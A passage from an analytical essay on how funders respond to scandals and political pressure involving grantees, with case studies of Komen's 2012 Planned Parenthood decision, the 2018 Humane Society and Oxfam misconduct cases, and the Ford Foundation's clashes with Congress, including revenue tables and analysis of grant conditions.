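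Komen denied any political motive. Its founder and chief executive, Nancy Brinker, gave another reason at a news conference on February 2. She said Planned Parenthood referred women elsewhere for mammograms, so it might not be the best use of Komen's money. This is hard to reconcile with the official explanation, because a ban that depended on the Stearns inquiry would end with the inquiry, but a preference for clinics with their own mammogram machines would have excluded Planned Parenthood indefinitely.

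Handel resigned on February 7. In her letter, she said she had supported the cut, but that the discussion began before she arrived and had approval at the highest levels (Henry, 2012, *Komen official quits after Planned Parenthood debacle*). She denied that anyone's political beliefs had shaped the decision, attributing it to Komen's mission and its need to distance itself from controversy (TheBlaze, 2012, *Pro-Life Komen VP Resigns After Planned Parenthood Defunding Debacle*).

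The anonymous accounts should be treated with some caution, since The Atlantic and the Huffington Post may have spoken to the same people. An internal memo that told employees to deny a political motive, reported by International Business Times, proves little, because Komen would have written much the same memo if the denial were true. Handel's letter is better evidence because she was defending the decision under her own name and still described a wish to get away from the controversy around one grantee. Komen probably wanted to stop funding Planned Parenthood and adopted a rule that let it do so. It is much less certain whether Komen's leaders opposed abortion or only wanted abortion opponents to leave them alone.

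### From the announcement to the apology

Komen's own affiliates were among the first to object. Seven in California said they strongly opposed the policy, and the affiliate in Aspen, Colorado, said it would keep funding its local Planned Parenthood partner despite it. A radiologist on the New York affiliate's medical advisory board planned to resign unless Komen changed the policy. More than two dozen US senators signed a letter asking Komen to reconsider, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Komen reverses decision to deny funding to Planned Parenthood*. Thousands of people wrote to Komen online, many promising to stop giving.

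Planned Parenthood had set up a fund for breast services as soon as the news broke. The Christian Science Monitor's *Money pours into Planned Parenthood. Was Susan G. Komen misunderstood?* reported that 6,000 donors pledged $400,000 on the first day, an average of about $67. The Amy and Lee Fikes' Foundation of Dallas and New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, each added $250,000. Planned Parenthood (2012) said the fund had received more than $3 million from thousands of people by February 3. Crary's report that day gave a lower figure of just over $900,000, which was still more than Komen gave Planned Parenthood in a year.

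Small donors could replace Komen's money because the sum was small and Planned Parenthood was famous. Planned Parenthood could also explain the loss in a sentence, and Komen had not accused it of misusing a grant. Planned Parenthood's new fund had taken in over four times what Komen gave in 2011, though a burst of donations does not recur every year as a renewed grant might. An obscure group that got a third of its budget from one foundation could not expect small donors to replace that money.

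### What the reversal promised

On Friday, February 3, Komen apologized "to the American public" and said it would change its criteria so that an investigation would disqualify a group only if it was "criminal and conclusive in nature and not political." It also said it would continue existing grants, including Planned Parenthood's, and "preserve their eligibility to apply for future grants."

Many news outlets reported that Komen had restored the funding. Within hours, the blog Student Activism pointed out that Komen had promised only to continue existing grants, which had never been at risk, and to let Planned Parenthood apply for new ones. A Komen board member told the Washington Post that it would be "highly unfair" to ask for a commitment to any organization outside the normal application process. He had a point, since a charity that chooses its grantees by competitive application can't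 honestly guarantee the result. But Komen could have said that it hoped to keep working with Planned Parenthood, and it didn't.

In practice most of the funding continued. Komen was to support at least 17 Planned Parenthood affiliates in 2012, one fewer than the year before, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Crosswalk's *Komen Still Giving to Planned Parenthood*. (The Post's count implies 18 for 2011, slightly below the 19 that other outlets gave.)

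### What happened to Komen

In March 2012, the Associated Press reported that three executives at Komen's Dallas headquarters were leaving, one of them for personal reasons (The Baylor Lariat, 2012). In August, Komen's president resigned and Brinker stepped down as chief executive (KFF Health News, *Komen Breast Cancer Charity Shakes Up Leadership*). At least six affiliate chief executives also left within six months (The NonProfit Times, *Komen Race Revenue Limping Along*). In a Harris Poll that ranked the reputations of 79 nonprofits, Komen fell from 2nd in 2011 to 56th in a survey that began the day the news broke (Nonprofit Quarterly, *Komen's Brand Equity Plummets According to Harris Poll*).

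The most widely repeated measure of the financial damage, a 22 percent fall in contributions, has been calculated in two ways from Komen's audited accounts. *Komen sees huge drop in donations after dispute*, an Associated Press report in The Spokesman-Review, compared contributions of about $164 million in the year to March 2012 with $128 million in the following year, excluding income from races and walks. Nonprofit Quarterly (2014) combined contributions, sponsorships and race entry fees, which fell by $77 million to $270 million. That is also a 22 percent drop, but the magazine wrongly called it a share of Komen's income, since total net revenue fell by about 18 percent.

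The table collects figures from the accounts, in millions of dollars. "Total raised" is the sum of contributions, income from the races, and income from the 3-Day, a series of 60-mile fundraising walks. It includes donated goods and services.

| Year to March | Contributions | Races and 3-Day | Total raised | Change in total raised | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 179.5 | 271.4 | 450.9 | | 439.0 |
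| 2012 | 163.9 | 257.9 | 421.7 | −6.5% | 399.0 |
| 2013 | about 128 | about 208 | 337.7 | −19.9% | 325.2 |
| 2014 | | | 293.3 | −13.2% | 287.4 |

The figures for 2011 and 2012 are from Susan G. Komen's *2011–2012 Annual Report*, and the later totals are from its audited statements. The Associated Press reported the separate amounts for 2013.

The decline began before the controversy could have caused much of it. The year to March 2012 had only two months left when the announcement came, and affiliates held fewer than a dozen of that year's 133 races before the books closed, according to The NonProfit Times' *The Race For Revenue*. If the total raised had dropped by another 6.5 percent the following year, it would have been about $394 million. Komen raised about $338 million, which leaves a shortfall of some $57 million attributable to the controversy. This estimate is rough because it rests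 on a single earlier year of decline, and net revenue had not fallen in at least the five years before that.

A comparison with similar charities makes the estimate less certain. Between 2012 and 2013, income fell by almost 16 percent at Komen's races and almost 27 percent at its 3-Day walks. The 30 largest fundraising event series in the country together lost under 3 percent, which suggests that Komen had a problem of its own. But the Avon Walk for Breast Cancer, run by a different charity, lost 15 percent, so people may have been tiring of breast cancer walks in general. The president of the trade group that compiled the figures suggested instead that donors had confused the charities and were punishing Avon for what Komen did. If he was right, the controversy hurt Avon too, and Avon's losses cannot serve as a baseline for Komen.

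Some affiliates gave more specific reasons for their lost support. In Seattle, 22 of the 133 outside events that raised money for the affiliate did not return the next year, compared with seven or eight in a normal year. The affiliate attributed 15 of the losses to the national decision. In Oregon, race income fell from $3.5 million to $2.85 million, and the affiliate's chief executive blamed the controversy for almost all of the drop. The director in Denver mostly blamed the economy for a slight decrease there.

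The one academic study of donors' reactions measured intentions rather than gifts. Kinsky, Drumheller and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of socially mediated public relations crises on planned behavior*, surveyed people online about Komen and Lowe's. Lowe's, a retailer, had angered the public by pulling its advertising from a television show about American Muslims. The study used the theory of planned behavior, which predicts people's intentions from their attitudes, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. Attitudes and social pressure had the most influence on whether people said they would donate or buy. Komen's donors may therefore have influenced one another as they left, much as a grantee's funders can.

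Komen's other grantees bore part of the cost. Its awards and grants fell from $119 million in the year to March 2013 to $87 million the following year, and its research spending fell from $69 million to $43 million over two years.

### Who controls a rule about investigations

Under Komen's original rule, anyone with the power to open an investigation could also make a grantee ineligible. Stearns did not have to prove anything, because Planned Parenthood lost its eligibility while his inquiry was still open. The rule also covered state and local investigations, so a hostile state or local official could in principle have disqualified any of the more than 1,900 nonprofits in their area that Komen and its affiliates were funding. Such a rule gives a grantee's opponents a new reason to ask for an inquiry, since the grantee loses its eligibility even if the inquiry later finds no wrongdoing.

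Komen's revised criterion removes most of this power. A congressional committee cannot prosecute anyone, so an inquiry like Stearns's could not meet the new test by itself. David Egan, who helped run Komen's Minnesota affiliate, told MPR News that he would not want any organization penalized over an investigation that might have no basis (*Minn. Komen branch lauds Planned Parenthood funding reversal*).

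The new criterion also has a drawback. Criminal cases take years, so a charity whose treasurer was stealing from it could remain eligible until a court convicted him. Komen would still have to decide which investigations were political. A funder can avoid both extremes by treating an investigation as a reason to ask questions, as the MacArthur Foundation's grant agreement does with allegations of misconduct.

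### The cost of leaving and the cost of staying

Komen tried to escape a controversy and made it far larger. Funding Planned Parenthood does not seem to have hurt Komen much before 2012. Anti-abortion groups had pressed it to stop, and Handel wrote that the issue had long worried Komen officials. But Komen kept funding Planned Parenthood throughout the five years to March 2012, and its net revenue was 30 percent higher at the end of that period than at the start, even after a decline in the final year. It might have grown faster without those grants, though nothing in its accounts suggests so.

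The exit alerted donors to grants they had probably never heard of. The reversal then offended opponents of abortion. Eric Scheidler of the Pro-Life Action League advised supporters not to donate until they saw what Komen did next. Because donors learned of the cut and the reversal only three days apart, nobody can tell how much Komen lost from each. It might have lost less if it had stuck to either decision.

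Komen was more vulnerable to a backlash than an endowed foundation because it depended on runners and walkers who could choose another cause the next spring. Its affiliates were vulnerable too, but the national board made the decision, and some affiliates felt blindsided. Komen later added a second affiliate representative to its board and created a council through which affiliates could report to it.

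## When a grantee's leader is accused: the Humane Society and Oxfam, 2018

In early 2018, leaders and staff at two large charities, the Humane Society of the United States and the British aid charity Oxfam GB, faced accusations of sexual misconduct. Funders depended on the charities for most of the facts. Donors to the Humane Society asked for an inquiry two months before the press reported anything. The UK government learned only in 2018 about sexual misconduct that Oxfam had investigated in 2011.

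### The Humane Society's vote

Wayne Pacelle had run the Humane Society, one of the country's most prominent animal welfare groups, since 2004. In October 2017, Rachel Perman, who directed charitable giving at the vegetarian food company Tofurky, heard a conference speaker urge donors to look into the staff, boards and policies of animal charities. A month later she wrote to all 31 members of the Humane Society's board to ask for an independent review of 15 years of sexual harassment complaints, as the journalist Marc Gunther (2018) reported in *The latest*. One member replied with an insult, and the chair, Eric Bernthal, apologized for it. Another donor, Nicole Brodeur, questioned people she knew at the charity. She said she and her husband had never thought to consider workplace culture when they gave money, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2018).

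The Humane Society's board hired a law firm on December 20 after an anonymous complaint about Pacelle, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *HSUS CEO resigns amid sexual harassment claims*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy revealed the investigation on January 25, and the Washington Post published the investigation's findings four days later. The lawyers had interviewed 33 witnesses and recorded complaints from three women about incidents in 2005, 2006 and 2012, including an unwanted kiss and a sexual proposition. They also found that the charity had offered settlements to three former employees who said it had dismissed or demoted them after they spoke up. Pacelle denied all the allegations.

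Jim Greenbaum, whose foundation had given $100,000 in 2017, asked the board to make Pacelle step aside during the investigation. He argued that employees would hesitate to come forward against a man who was still their boss.

On February 1 the board held a seven-hour conference call and voted 17 to 9, with two abstentions, to keep Pacelle. The Portland Press Herald reported that he spoke for about ten minutes, but the members did not hear from the lawyer who had investigated him. Three people familiar with the discussion said most members had calculated that losing Pacelle would do the charity more damage than keeping him. Bernthal said the board had not found credible evidence for many of the allegations. Bosman, Stevens and Bromwich (2018) reported in *Humane Society C.E.O. Resigns Amid Sexual Harassment Allegations* that the board also ended the inquiry before it was finished. Seven members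 resigned in protest, and Pacelle resigned the next day.

Open Philanthropy, which observers believed was the Humane Society's largest donor, had given about $4.9 million to the charity and its international affiliates. Open Philanthropy's executive director told Gunther (2018), in *Times Up*, that the funder had asked Bernthal for a prompt explanation and would reevaluate its funding based on what it learned. Animal Charity Evaluators, a nonprofit that recommends animal charities to donors, had already deleted praise of Pacelle from its review. *ACE's Decision to Rescind our Recommendation of The Humane Society* shows that the nonprofit withdrew its recommendation of the Humane Society's farm animal program only after he had left, so the withdrawal cannot have helped force him out.

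### What the donors changed

The board voted to keep Pacelle even though major donors had already objected. Within a day, seven directors had left, accusers had spoken publicly under their own names, a lobbyist had ended her contract, and more donors had threatened to leave. Nobody can tell how much the donors influenced what followed. Their money gave them limited power, since Greenbaum's gift and a similar one from Brodeur and her husband came to about 0.1 percent of the charity's 2017 revenue of $209 million. Even Open Philanthropy's grants over several years equaled little more than 2 percent of that year's revenue. The donors' public statements and their support for employees who were risking their careers probably mattered more than their money.

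After the resignation, donors asked for a new chair, a new investigation and an apology to the women, according to the National Organization for Women's *The Humane Society Must Clean Up Its Mess*. The charity apologized. After women who worked there hired a lawyer, it began what it called a reconciliation process, led by the lawyer Kate Kimpel, who heard from about 120 people. In March 2019 the board's new co-chairs said there had been more victims and "more bad actors" than previously known, according to Gunther's *Accountability?* (2019). They named nobody and kept the details confidential, so their statement supports the complainants' general account but does not establish what any particular person did.

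Bernthal and two other directors who had backed Pacelle stayed on the board. Partly for that reason, Greenbaum and Tofurky were still withholding money in early 2019, according to *At the Humane Society of the US, unfinished business about #metoo* (Gunther, 2019). The charity's revenue fell in 2018, but its chief executive would not say by how much. Open Philanthropy had made no donation since 2017. By May 2022 it was supporting the charity again, and its *Humane Society of the United States* grant records list $250,000 for the legal defense of a California farm animal law.

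### What Oxfam told its funders in 2011

On July 12, 2011, a senior employee reported that some of Oxfam GB's foreign staff in Haiti, where it was providing earthquake relief, were regularly using prostitutes in Oxfam accommodation. The country director admitted doing so and resigned, and Oxfam allowed him "a phased and dignified exit" in return for cooperation. It found six people guilty of gross misconduct. Oxfam GB's *Written Evidence to International Development Select Committee* says that it dismissed four and that two left before the investigation ended, though press reports in 2018 counted three resignations. The same document records what Oxfam disclosed at the time:

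| Date in 2011 | Recipient | What Oxfam disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| August 5 | UK aid department | It was investigating alleged misconduct in Haiti |
| August 18 | UK aid department | The country director had resigned; the misconduct did not involve fraud |
| August 25 | Charity Commission | It had disciplined nine staff and dismissed some, for reasons including inappropriate sexual behavior; no evidence of abuse of beneficiaries |
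| September 5 | UK aid department | Six staff had broken its code of conduct, including by bullying and abuse of power; no beneficiaries were involved |

Oxfam told the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, that the misconduct was sexual, but did not tell the Department for International Development (DFID), which was funding Oxfam. The Commission replied that it had no regulatory concerns. DFID later confirmed in a memorandum, printed in the UK Parliament's *Sexual exploitation and abuse in the aid sector*, that none of the three letters it received mentioned sexual misconduct.

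The September letter also reassured DFID more than the evidence justified. The Commission later found that Oxfam had not adequately checked whether any of the victims were minors or reported allegations of child abuse. DFID could have asked what "abuse of power" meant and how Oxfam knew that no beneficiaries were involved, but its memorandum does not mention any such questions.

### The UK government's two pauses

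The Times reported the Haiti misconduct in February 2018. By February 10 the UK government was reviewing its work with Oxfam, according to DFID's *Sexual exploitation by Oxfam staff in Haiti* (2018). DFID had given the charity nearly £32 million in one year, as The Independent reported in *Government reviews work with Oxfam after sex allegations against staff in Haiti*. Oxfam then stopped bidding for new UK aid. The government's *UK aid funding open to Oxfam* (2022) calls this a voluntary withdrawal, while some press reports called it a ban. Oxfam had little to gain by refusing to withdraw while the government was reviewing their whole relationship.

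About 7,000 regular donors left after the scandal, according to Civil Society's *Government blocks Oxfam funding amid abuse claims*. Oxfam GB's chief executive resigned, although he had only taken the job in 2013.

The Charity Commission published the results of its inquiry in June 2019, after considering more than 7,000 items of evidence. It found mismanagement in Oxfam's handling of the Haiti case and in its safeguarding, the protection of people from abuse by a charity's staff. As late as 2017, Oxfam had still not provided the extra money it had promised for safeguarding. The Commission issued an official warning and ordered the trustees to submit an action plan by June 30. Devex's *Oxfam* quotes the Commission's impression that a wish "to protect donor and stakeholder relationships" had influenced how Oxfam handled the matter, though the Commission did not accuse Oxfam of a cover-up.

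Oxfam became eligible for new UK money again in early 2021. About a month later, the government stopped considering it for new funding because of allegations against staff in the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to the BBC article *Oxfam*. The government lifted this second pause on November 10, 2022, citing a new national safeguarding adviser, a network of specialists and staff training on how to report concerns. Together, the two pauses kept Oxfam from bidding for more than four and a half years.

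Both the prospect of renewed funding and the Commission's order gave Oxfam a reason to make these changes. Soon after the scandal broke, the wider Oxfam confederation had also promised to more than triple its annual safeguarding budget, to £720,000. Oxfam survived the loss comfortably. On the day the pause ended, it reported that income had risen by £28.7 million to £373 million, helped by trading and fundraising, according to Civil Society's *Government lifts Oxfam's funding ban as charity reports £373m income*. The extra income did not necessarily help people in the places where Oxfam would have used UK aid.

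### Responses short of leaving

A funder has several choices between carrying on as before and leaving. Each puts costs on people other than the funder:

| Response | The accused | Complainants | Staff | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the board for the facts | Outsiders hear unproven claims | Details may reveal who they are | Some time | Little direct cost, but any abuse may continue |
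| Pause new grants | The pause may look like a verdict | Colleagues may blame them for lost money | Frozen hiring, possible layoffs | New services start late or never |
| Pay for an independent investigation | Months under suspicion, with a chance of being cleared | They must describe events again | Interviews and uncertainty | Little, if the funder adds money for it |
| Attach governance conditions | Possible loss of authority or the job | New rules may bring them no personal remedy | More training and reporting | Less money for services unless the funder covers the cost |
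| Fund programs through another body | Little; may stay in charge | Their employer may change nothing | Jobs may move elsewhere | A disrupted handover, or worse service if the new body lacks experience |

Asking the board takes little effort, but the board may not know the answer or want to give it. In its 2016 review, Animal Charity Evaluators relied mainly on contacts the Humane Society had designated. It knew that the head of the farm animal program had just changed jobs, but not that this reflected a workplace problem. Six women had complained about his behavior. The evaluator has since added confidential interviews, usually with two people at each charity who are not in its leadership and are chosen largely at random. The interviewer removes identifying details from the notes, and each interviewee edits them before any colleague sees them.

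A reporting clause like the MacArthur Foundation's might not have helped, because it covers legal claims of harassment but not complaints to a charity's own personnel department or settlements reached before anyone files a claim.

The Humane Society's first inquiry was weak in a different way: the board that commissioned it could also stop it. A funder that pays for an investigation can insist that the investigator finish the work and report to every director. It should also agree with the charity in advance on what the charity will publish. Witnesses spoke to Kimpel on a promise of confidentiality, and donors then complained that the findings stayed secret. The charity could have published what its board knew and did without releasing anyone's testimony.

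Conditions work best when grantees know how to meet them. On February 1, 2018, Open Philanthropy's program officer for farm animal welfare said he would tell all his grantees to have rigorous harassment policies. He offered eligible grantees money for legal or personnel consultants, and warned that he might withdraw or not renew funding if they didn't act. The UK government, by contrast, gave no end date when it began its second pause on Oxfam. The Disasters Emergency Committee, which runs joint appeals for British aid charities, kept Oxfam eligible after the Commission's report and said it would closely monitor the promised reforms, according to the committee's *Oxfam*.

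Funders can protect beneficiaries by funding the same work through another organization, but only if that organization can do it. Giving to one part of the accused charity may not bypass its leaders. Animal Charity Evaluators warned in *HSUS Farm Animal Protection Campaign* that it could not tell how much donations to the program would increase the program's budget, because the wider Humane Society paid some of its costs. Gifts in kind are easier to direct. While Tofurky was withholding money from the Humane Society, it sent vegetarian roasts to retired laboratory chimpanzees at one of the charity's affiliates.

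### How donors react to scandals

People seem to judge charities more harshly than companies for the same kind of wrongdoing. In *The moral disillusionment model of organisational transgressions*, Hornsey, Mangan and colleagues (2020) found that consumers reacted more negatively to ethical lapses when a nonprofit committed them. People expect nonprofits to do good, so a lapse disappoints them more. They may react more harshly even when the charity's programs work as well as before.

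*Nonprofit scandals* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2023) is a systematic review of research in this field, which covers trust, donations, governance and apologies. Researchers had studied volunteers less than donors, but a later study examined how volunteers reason about unethical conduct. ERNOP, a European network for research on philanthropy, summarizes it in a research note (2026). One strategy the study considers is moral decoupling, in which a person condemns an act but judges the wrongdoer's performance separately. The moral intensity of the scandal, roughly how serious a wrong it seemed, directly affected volunteers' willingness to donate but had no significant effect on their volunteering. A charity might therefore keep its volunteers but lose their donations. The study measured willingness, which may differ from what people later do.

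After a scandal at one charity, donors may distrust similar organizations and give less to all of them, or they may move their gifts to the accused charity's rivals. The second effect seems to have been stronger at the Humane Society, since Gunther reported that its revenue fell while donations to other animal welfare groups grew. He gave no figures for either change, and donations to the other groups might have grown anyway. Komen's case could be an example of the first effect, if donors really did give less to the Avon walks because of Komen's decision. A convincing test would compare how gifts to similar charities and gifts to charities in unrelated fields changed after a scandal, instead of asking donors about trust.

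The new obligations for uninvolved charities are easier to see. Open Philanthropy's program officer set new expectations for all his grantees, including those nobody had accused. DFID collected assurances about safeguarding from aid organizations and planned an international conference on abuse in the sector. The burden is heavier for small charities relative to their size, because writing a policy costs about the same for five employees as for fifty.

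### Do threats to withdraw money encourage concealment?

If funders leave whenever a grantee reports misconduct, its leaders have a financial reason to keep quiet. Suppose a charity would lose £2 million by reporting an incident now, and £10 million if a newspaper exposed it later. Counting only the money, hiding the incident pays if the chance of exposure is below 20 percent, since a 20 percent chance of losing £10 million is an expected loss of £2 million. If funders promise to stand by a charity that reports promptly, and the cost of reporting falls to £500,000, hiding pays only if the chance is below 5 percent. Funders can also make concealment more expensive. If exposure would cost £20 million and reporting still cost £2 million, hiding would pay only if the chance were below 10 percent.

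The Charity Commission's view of Oxfam's motives and the UK government's second pause both support the objection. Oxfam had suspended two employees in Congo after complaints of corruption and intimidation, and said this showed its commitment to tackling abuses of power. The government stopped considering new funding anyway. It may have had good reason to doubt Oxfam's systems, but another charity could conclude that acting on complaints offers little protection.

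Grantees also conceal misconduct for reasons other than explicit threats from funders. Oxfam left sexual misconduct out of its letters in 2011, though there is no sign that DFID had threatened to end its funding, and says it withheld details from the press on legal advice. ACORN hid its embezzlement for eight years while its funders suspected nothing. A funder that promised never to leave would remove one reason for secrecy, but leaders would still want to protect their jobs and reputations. After the Humane Society's board shut down its own inquiry, donors used the threat of leaving to demand more disclosure.

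The objection therefore applies most to funders that punish a grantee for reporting a case, and much less to a funder that helps the grantee investigate a promptly reported case and leaves only if the leaders conceal it, retaliate against complainants or refuse to act. Under that policy, individuals can still lose their jobs for misconduct while the organization keeps its grants. The funder must also accept that better reporting may increase the number of recorded cases. Andrew Mitchell, the UK development minister, made that point when he restored Oxfam's eligibility for government funding in 2022, saying the government wanted "more reporting and better responses to cases."

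## The Ford Foundation and Congress, 1967–1969 and 2003–2004

Unlike Komen, an endowed foundation doesn't depend on donors who can leave, but Congress decides how to tax it and what it may fund. Members of Congress twice attacked the Ford Foundation, one of the largest in the United States, for its choice of grantees. The first time, Congress passed a law that still restricts every US private foundation. The second time, Congress passed no law, but Ford put new restrictions on its own grantees.

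### Cleveland and the Kennedy aides

In 1967 Ford gave $175,000 to the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a civil rights group, for work in Cleveland, Ohio, that included registering voters. That November Carl Stokes became the first Black mayor of a major US city, winning by 1,851 votes, according to Capital Research Center's *The Ford Foundation, the 1967 Cleveland Mayoral Election* (2021). The center is a conservative critic of foundations, but it draws on academic histories. One of them reports more than 25,000 newly registered voters, close to three-quarters of them Black, and gives Ford's money most of the credit.

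The margin was small enough that the drive may well have decided the election. According to its own memorandum, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, another Ford grantee, spent $27,899 of Ford's money on registration in Cleveland in the hope of electing Stokes. Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, defended voter registration as an alternative to "rocks and fire bombs." But the complaint that tax-exempt money had helped a candidate was fair.

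In 1968, after Senator Robert Kennedy was assassinated, Ford gave members of Kennedy's staff fellowships worth about $131,000. *Target Ford*, a 2006 article in The Nation, counts eight recipients, while Capital Research Center's *Tax Reform 1969* counts six.

Wright Patman, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had been investigating foundations since 1961. He was mainly concerned with rich families who moved company shares into a foundation to avoid tax while keeping control of the company. HistPhil (2020), a blog on the history of philanthropy, notes that his reports did not show how common such abuses were. Congress's tax-writing committees had little respect for him, but his allegations influenced public opinion and the eventual law.

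On February 18, 1969, the first day of House hearings on tax reform, Patman raised both the Cleveland grant and the Kennedy fellowships, and proposed a 20 percent tax on foundations' gross income. Bundy's testimony angered the committee. Alan Pifer, who ran the Carnegie Corporation, another large foundation, later said that much of the scrutiny "revolved around Bundy and his arrogance," according to Capital Research Center. But Thomas Troyer, a lawyer who worked with the Council on Foundations while Congress was writing the law, traced Congress's concerns about foundations back more than two decades.

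### What the Tax Reform Act of 1969 did

The Act imposed a 4 percent excise tax on a foundation's net investment income and required it to distribute 6 percent of its assets each year. A foundation with $100 million in assets and $5 million in net investment income would have owed $200,000 in tax and would have had to distribute about $6 million. Congress later lowered the payout requirement to 5 percent.

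The Act also bars private foundations from spending money on lobbying or on influencing a particular election. It enforces the ban by taxing the spending, and managers who knowingly approve it can owe tax too. The ban also covers grants earmarked for lobbying, but a foundation may give general operating support to a public charity that does some lawful lobbying.

The rule on voter registration would exclude a grant like the one in Cleveland, which went to one city just before its mayoral election. A foundation may pay for a registration drive only through a nonpartisan organization that works in five or more states and does not limit its work to one election period. The organization may get no more than a quarter of its support from any one source, according to AUC Woodruff Library's *What is the Tax Reform Act of 1969?*. Congressional staff explained, in a passage reprinted by Philanthropy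 Daily, that foundations had sometimes spent money in ways "clearly designed to favor certain candidates."

Congress also responded to the Kennedy fellowships. A foundation that gives individuals money for travel or study must now choose them by an objective procedure that the IRS has approved in advance.

The Act required foundations to monitor certain grants, a duty called expenditure responsibility. It applies mainly when the grantee is not a public charity, such as another private foundation, a business, or a foreign group that the funder has not found to be the equivalent of a US public charity. The foundation must make all reasonable efforts to see that the grantee spends the money only on the grant's purpose, obtain full reports from the grantee, and report on the grant to the IRS.

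### Ford and the Durban conference

In October 2003 the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA), a news service for Jewish newspapers, published a series by the journalist Edwin Black on Ford grantees at the 2001 United Nations conference against racism in Durban, South Africa. Some people at the conference had handed out antisemitic leaflets, and a declaration by nongovernmental groups had accused Israel of genocide and called for its complete isolation. Black focused on LAW, a Palestinian human rights group that had received $1.1 million from Ford since 1997. He alleged that its staff had held leading positions on committees at Durban and run workshops attacking Israel.

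Ford's spokesman first said the foundation saw "no reason to make any changes," JTA reported. On November 3 Representative Jerrold Nadler, a liberal Democrat from New York, gave Ford's president, Susan Berresford, a letter that he and 19 colleagues signed. It urged Ford to stop funding groups that promoted antisemitism or violence. Two Republican senators, Rick Santorum and Charles Grassley, wanted a formal inquiry, and Grassley chaired the committee that handled tax law.

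Berresford answered Nadler on November 17 with a five-page letter. According to JTA's *Ford to stop funding hate groups*, which Black wrote himself, she said Ford had not had "a complete picture" of what its grantees did at Durban. She announced that Ford would stop funding LAW, audit more of its grantees and add new terms to every grant agreement.

Ford had a reason to stop funding LAW that was unrelated to Durban. Ford and other donors had hired Ernst & Young to audit the group. The firm concluded in March 2003 that about 40 percent of LAW's $9.2 million in foreign funding had been diverted or misappropriated, according to JTA. That December, five European donors filed a criminal complaint over the money. In her letter, Berresford acknowledged that LAW had a new board and new leaders, but said they had not yet shown adequate financial control.

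Ford made the announcement eight months after the audit but only one month after the series. The audit had probably already made LAW hard to defend, and pressure from Congress probably determined when and how publicly Ford withdrew. A less likely explanation is that Ford waited to give the new leaders time to reform. LAW no longer existed by 2006.

### New terms for every grantee

In January 2004 Ford sent the new terms to about 5,000 grantees. Each had to agree not to "promote or engage in violence, terrorism, bigotry or the destruction of ..." and not to pass money to any group that did. The terms covered everything the grantee spent, including money from other funders. The Rockefeller Foundation adopted a narrower clause on terrorism.

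Nadler's office negotiated the wording with Ford and several Jewish organizations. Berresford told The Nation that nobody had forced the wording on Ford and that it stated the foundation's values.

In April the provosts of nine universities, including Harvard, Stanford and Columbia, objected in writing that Ford's clause tried to regulate "behavior and speech beyond the scope of the grant," according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Universities Protest Rules Imposed by 2 Foundations* (2004). Columbia, for instance, had hosted a Palestinian film festival in 2003. If a critic could argue that one film promoted the destruction of a state, all of Columbia's Ford grants might be at risk. The provosts proposed using the MacArthur Foundation's terms, which required grantees to obey the laws against financing terrorism and to check recipients against government lists.

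Ford refused to change the clause but offered side letters explaining that it covered only a university's official speech and conduct and whatever the university explicitly endorsed, not what professors or students said. Harvard accepted in the summer of 2004. Marks reported in Harvard's student newspaper (*Colleges Battle New Grant Wording*) that Columbia held out for a narrower definition of official speech, one that would exclude hiring and curriculum decisions. Eight of the nine had settled by the end of the year, and Stanford was the last to do so (Barnes, 2006).

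Richard Saller, the provost of the University of Chicago, was less worried about Ford itself than about interest groups using the clause as leverage. Anyone who disliked a grantee could now accuse it of breaking its grant agreement.

In October 2004 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which defends free speech, turned down $1.15 million from Ford and Rockefeller. Its director, Anthony Romero, warned in *ACLU Declines Ford and Rockefeller Grants Due to Restrictive Funding Agreement* that terms such as "bigotry" were too vague to accept. The ACLU sometimes defends racists' right to speak, and one board member asked whether defending the Ku Klux Klan would count as supporting bigotry. Ford offered to state in a side letter that it would not hold the ACLU responsible for its clients' speech, according to The New York Sun's *ACLU Rejects $1.1 Million from Ford, Rockefeller*, but the ACLU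 declined that too.

Romero had worked at Ford for ten years, and in 2003 he privately advised Berresford to copy the language of existing federal law, including an antiterrorism act that the ACLU was fighting. He later called the advice a mistake.

The Drug Policy Alliance, which campaigns to change drug laws, also refused and returned $200,000. Ford's vice president, Marta Tellado, said in *Taken for Granted* that by 2006 grantees had signed about 4,500 of the new letters and only a handful had declined. Scott Sherman, who wrote the Nation article, replied that most grantees could not afford to challenge Ford. The ACLU's national office was spending about $44 million a year, so the money it gave up was under 3 percent of its budget. A small group that relied on Ford for half its income would have had to close programs to do the same. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of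 how many grantees found the terms acceptable.

Nadler argued that a private foundation, unlike the government, need not be neutral between viewpoints, and that Sherman had found no case in which Ford used the clause to restrict legitimate speech. Both points are sound, but Sherman could not easily have found a grantee that had quietly dropped a conference or a publication to be safe. This is called a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear punishment or attack.

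In 2005 the Justice Department also cited Ford's clause in court to help defend a rule that made charities check their staff against terrorism watch lists before they could receive donations from federal employees. Rockefeller revised its own terms for 2006 in a way that satisfied the ACLU.

### What the law forbids and what foundations avoid

After 1969, Ford could not legally repeat its Cleveland grant. In 2003, financing terrorist groups was already illegal, but no law required a foundation to make grantees renounce bigotry. Ford's terms went well beyond what the law required, while MacArthur's stayed close to it.

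The same gap exists for other kinds of grants:

| Subject | What the law forbids | What it allows | What a cautious foundation may also avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Grants earmarked for lobbying | General support for a public charity that lobbies | Any grantee that lobbies |
| Voter registration | Paying for a drive in one city before one election | Grants to nonpartisan groups that meet the Act's conditions | All work on voting |
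| Terrorism | Funding people or groups that the government has designated | Grants to lawful groups with unpopular views | Any group working in a conflict that divides Americans |

Foundations can reasonably be more cautious than the law requires, because an investigation is expensive and distracting even for a foundation that has done nothing wrong, as Mintz (2026) points out in *Inside Job*. Mintz, the MacArthur Foundation's general counsel, was giving his personal views on the federal pressure that began in 2025. He thinks the board should decide with the chief executive how much risk to accept, after lawyers have explained the law. He also warns foundations against obeying rules that do not yet exist. If counsel says only that a grant is "risky," the trustees may not learn whether it would break the law or merely attract a hostile letter from a senator.

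### Did these episodes make foundations cautious for decades?

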